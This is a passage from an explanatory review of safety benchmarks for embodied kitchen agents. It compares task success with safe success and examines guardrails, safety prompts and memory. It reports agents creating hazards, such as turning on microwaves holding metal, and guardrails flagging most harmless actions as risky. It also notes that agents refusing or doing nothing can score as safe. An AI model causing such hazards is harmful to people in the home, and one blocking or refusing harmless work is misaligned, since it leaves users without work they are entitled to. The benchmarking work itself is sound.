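| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5% / 27.3% | 49.1% / 29.8% | 57.1% / 45.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.5% / 22.5% | 22.5% / 13.8% | 30.0% / 15.0% |

With only a general reminder, GPT-4o completed most of the chores but broke a safety condition in more than half of those it completed.

Lu and colleagues also report the share of triggered conditions that an agent met, counting only those triggered by its own actions. An agent that does very little can get a perfect score, though one that does nothing triggers no conditions and gets no score. When told the conditions, Qwen2.5-VL-32B took 100% of the precautions it needed before risky steps but completed fewer than 2% of its tasks. Its other scores imply that it triggered 21 of the later conditions for each of these precautions, so the 100% may come from a single case.

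*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer chores. The model reads a complete description of a kitchen and writes its whole plan before a text-based simulator carries it out. The 243 tasks take about 22 steps on average, in scenes with about 96 objects and 12 potential hazards, such as a dirty plate, an expired potato or a metal spoon in the microwave.

Without safety examples or guidelines, Gemini 3 Pro and the much smaller Qwen3-4B both avoided every hazard in 91 tasks. Gemini completed 87 of those 91 tasks and Qwen only 29. The two models would have tied in a ranking by safety alone, and an agent that submitted an empty plan would presumably have ranked above both.

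*SafeMind* has 5,558 samples, each an instruction with a picture, and uses GPT-4 to judge the agent's plans. About half the samples come from pairs in which one instruction is dangerous, such as pouring hot water near a dog, and the other is safe. The agent should refuse the dangerous instruction and carry out the safe one, so an agent that refuses everything gets only one of the two right.

Other samples pair a harmless instruction with a hazardous scene, such as turning on a microwave that has a cat inside. GPT-4o avoided harm in 19.1% of these scenes, and in 18.2% it also completed the chore. With ReAct, a design that makes the model reason before each action, it avoided harm in 42.2% but safely completed the chore in only 20.2%, so nearly all of the improvement in safety came from scenes where it didn't complete the chore.

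*SafetyALFRED* puts hazards into 30 simulated kitchens, such as a burner left on or a phone in the sink. The agent has to remove the hazard, so doing nothing isn't safe. A run counts as finished only if the model chooses the expected action at every step of the chore. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 examples, with both a picture and a written description of each scene.

| | Chore finished | Chore not finished |
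|---|---|---|
| Safe | 27% | 36% |
| Unsafe | 16% | 21% |

Gemini and Qwen3-VL-32B were no less likely to finish the chore in safe runs than in unsafe ones. Gemini finished 43% of both, while Qwen3-VL-32B finished 36% of its safe runs and 23% of its unsafe ones. The paper's claim of a trade-off between safety and finishing the chore is based on safe runs failing more often than they succeeded. These figures don't show such a trade-off, because both models' unsafe runs also failed more often than they succeeded.

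### A skill called "wait for cooked"

These benchmarks mostly test how language and vision-language models plan. None of the agents learned its chore by reinforcement learning, and *SafetyALFRED* states in a footnote that its use of the word "policy" doesn't imply reinforcement learning.

The agents also don't control the heat as the egg agent does. One of the 18 skills in IS-Bench is to wait until an object is cooked, so the agents don't have to judge doneness or choose between high and low heat, though they do have to remember to turn the stove off afterwards. IS-Bench's formal model gives each action a single fixed result, whereas high heat in the egg model sometimes adds two levels instead of one.

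A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent could stop cooking after the egg is done but before it burns. A bad score isn't evidence against reinforcement learning either. An agent trained on the egg task with a separate constraint on burning would have learned from burnt eggs, while a language model has to recall what it has read about kitchens. The trained agent would also have no prompt to which a designer could add a safety reminder.

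The scoring methods do carry over. Wagner and colleagues' rule of giving no credit for unsafe episodes already works much like safe success.

### Knowing about a hazard and avoiding it

Asking a model whether a scene is dangerous is much easier than running it through a chore, so it would be convenient if the answers predicted how the model behaves. *SafetyALFRED* tested whether they do by having one copy of each model identify hazards and another copy choose actions in the same scenes. The table gives results for models that received written descriptions of the scenes.

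| Model | Hazards identified | Hazards dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 1.5-ER | 77.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.2% | 19.7% |

Without the descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 52.5% of hazards and dealt with 33.1%. One of the widest gaps between identifying hazards and dealing with them was for metal or flammable objects in a microwave. Qwen3-VL-32B identified 75.7% of these hazards but dealt with 0.7%. Across all the models, over half of the wrong actions in these scenes were closing the microwave or turning it on.

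Both columns are imperfect measures. In scenes with no added hazard, Gemini 2.5 Pro still reported one 87% of the time. It couldn't get credit just by reporting a hazard every time, because in scenes with an added hazard it had to name the right one. But a robot that raised false alarms this often would be hard to work with. The second column may be too low, since a model had to give both the one expected action and the label "Remove Hazard". The models saw a correct history of actions at each step, so they never had to recover from their own mistakes.

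*CAPSafe* found a similar gap between judging single actions and planning safely. Qwen3-32B was the best of nine models at judging single actions, with 92.6% accuracy, but its safe success rate in planning was only 15.6% without safety help. Part of this gap comes from the number of hazards in a task. Qwen recognised 91.8% of unsafe actions, and if it had caught each of 12 hazards independently with that probability, it would have avoided all of them in 36% of tasks, not far above the actual 28%. The number of hazards can't explain the gap for Gemini 3 Pro, which recognised 99.2% of unsafe actions. The same calculation predicts that it would avoid every hazard in 91% of tasks, but it did so in only 37%.

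Lu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is noticing risks, since GPT-4o's rate of safe success doubled when they told it the conditions. *SafetyALFRED* suggests that noticing is not enough. When its researchers gave one copy of Qwen3-VL-32B's warnings to the copy doing the chore, the second copy dealt with 32.5% of hazards, up from 19.7% but still well below the 57.2% the model could identify.

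The two results may be compatible because a condition such as "the stove is turned off" gives the agent a goal, while a warning may only describe the danger. The effect of warnings also varied by hazard. They raised the same model's success with microwave hazards from 0.7% to 71.1%, but lowered it from 71.2% to 43.7% for burners left on.

### Safety prompts

Telling a model to list the risks before planning had mixed results in IS-Bench. GPT-4o's task success rate fell by 27.5 percentage points, but the share of all chores it completed safely stayed the same, so the whole drop was in chores completed unsafely. This is an improvement only if the owner would rather have a chore left undone than done dangerously.

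Gemini 2.5 Pro's safe success rate rose 10 points and its task success rate fell about 4, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on both. The proprietary models' percentages are all multiples of 1.25, which suggests that each model ran on 80 scenarios. If so, Gemini's gain in safe success would be only eight scenarios.

Farag and colleagues gave models written guidelines and example plans that avoided hazards. They then also asked each model to review its own plan before the simulator ran it. The table again shows task success, then safe success.

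| Model | No safety help | Examples and guidelines | With a review as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.4% / 35.8% | 93.8% / 76.1% | 90.1% / 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% / 25.9% | 82.3% / 53.5% | 78.6% / 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% / 25.1% | 79.8% / 53.1% | 60.9% / 48.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% / 11.9% | 44.4% / 26.7% | 42.4% / 29.2% |

The examples and guidelines at least doubled safe success for all four models, with little or no loss of task success. The review helped some models further, but it lowered safe success for GPT-5 mini because the model completed fewer tasks. A test that reported only violations would have missed this decline, since the share of the model's plans without a hazard rose from 60.9% to 70.0%.

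The gains may be smaller in an unfamiliar kitchen because the guidelines summarised the hazards in the test. Without the examples, the guidelines barely helped the smaller open models.

### Guardrails and memory

A *guardrail* is a separate model that checks each action before the agent takes it. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained two small vision-language models as guardrails, using 15,100 pairs of an image and a proposed action. The action was harmless in about half of the pairs. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip away is not.

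The larger guardrail classified 54.3% of 329 real-world cases correctly, compared with 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The set had roughly as many risky cases as harmless ones, so neither was much better than guessing. People got 85.6% right on a sample of the cases. Gemini's errors were mostly false alarms, and it flagged 83.3% of the harmless cases as risky.

False alarms add up over a plan. If a guardrail wrongly blocks one safe action in ten, only 53% of six-step plans (0.9⁶) will run without an interruption, and an interruption while the egg is on a hot stove can burn it.

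Choi and colleagues also tested guardrails on chores from IS-Bench by checking each guardrail's warnings at every step of prepared safe plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about 88% of the risky steps, but only 22% of its warnings were correct. The small guardrails raised fewer false alarms but missed more risks. The test did not measure whether an agent that receives these warnings completes more chores safely.

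Accurate warnings led to better choices. When warnings named the right type of risk and the right hazard, 90.4% of the planning models' next actions matched the precaution people had chosen, compared with 28.4% when both were wrong.

A guardrail that checks only the current image can't protect the agent from a hazard that is out of view. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that sees a power strip beside a plant, turns to fetch water, and then waters the plant when the strip is out of view. The paper's system, SafeMem, stores a graph of the objects the robot has seen and their relationships, such as "power strip near plant". A language model checks each proposed action against the graph. If it detects a risk, it sends the planner an explanation and a request for another action.

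The SafeMem tests used IS-Bench chores, with a single camera on the robot instead of the original five. All the methods in the table used GPT-4o for planning.

| Method | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a general reminder | 59% | 0% |
| List the risks first | 83% | 17% |
| Risk checks without the graph | 75% | 21% |
| Risk checks with the graph | 79% | 59% |

The graph accounts for most of the gain, and task success was at most 4 points lower than with the best other method. But the scores within each type of hazard are all multiples of a sixth, so there may have been only a few chores of each type, and a larger test could give quite different numbers.

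The planner could also keep proposing an action that the risk checker warns against, and the exchange would never end. To prevent this, the planner follows each warning only with a set probability. Suppose that probability is 90% and an egg-cooking planner keeps proposing high heat at level 2. If each decision is independent, the planner will take ten rounds on average to ignore a warning and take the risk. At 100%, it would never take the risk, but it might never finish cooking the egg.

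*SafeMind* tested another kind of memory, a list of 300 safety rules taken from 300 of its own tasks. Its agent looks up the relevant rules and checks its work against them as it interprets the task, plans and acts. It safely completed 59.8% of the remaining tasks with a hazardous scene, compared with 26.1% for the best of five other designs. It also completed 93.8% of ordinary tasks, about the same as the best of the others. Because the rules came from the same collection of tasks as the test, they probably fit the test better than they would fit a real home.

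### What a safe score can miss

A run counts as safe if it breaks none of the test's conditions, so the score depends on who wrote those conditions. For IS-Bench, GPT-4o proposed the safety principles, turned them into conditions that a program could check, and drafted a reference plan for each task. People then removed unsuitable principles and ran every reference plan in the simulator. Running the plans shows that an agent can meet the conditions, but the conditions may still miss some harms.

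The final list has 30 principles. Nine of them, including one against filling a pan to the top before heating it, were too hard to check in the simulator, so the researchers tested only whether models mentioned them. None of the 30 concerns burning food, so an agent that burnt the egg would break no safety condition, though it might fail its task goal.

Some conditions are also weaker than they sound. The stove condition has no deadline, so an agent can leave an empty burner on while it does several other chores and still pass.

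Other conditions may be too strict. An open cabinet counts against safe success as much as metal in a running microwave. Farag and colleagues partly address this by having two language models rate the severity of each hazard. In 28 of 30 comparisons, a majority of three human judges agreed with the ratings on which hazard was worse. The ratings show which kinds of hazard remain, but the safe success rate still treats them all alike.

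The simulations leave out much of what makes a kitchen dangerous. In IS-Bench, nothing changes unless the agent acts, so no child walks in and the agent has unlimited time to think. *CAPSafe* gives the model a perfect description of every object, which a real robot would have to work out from its cameras. *SafeMind* criticises simulators in which objects can float in mid-air, but its own test uses generated pictures and never carries out the plans.

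Harms that nobody listed are the hardest to test for, including with SENTINEL's formal checks. A kitchen test could use SafeLife's method of comparing the room with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing, but someone would still have to decide which differences were harmful.

People could also inspect a random sample of the runs that the program marked as safe. If they inspected 59 runs and found no harm in any of them, the designer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the runs marked safe contained a harm that the inspectors would have noticed.
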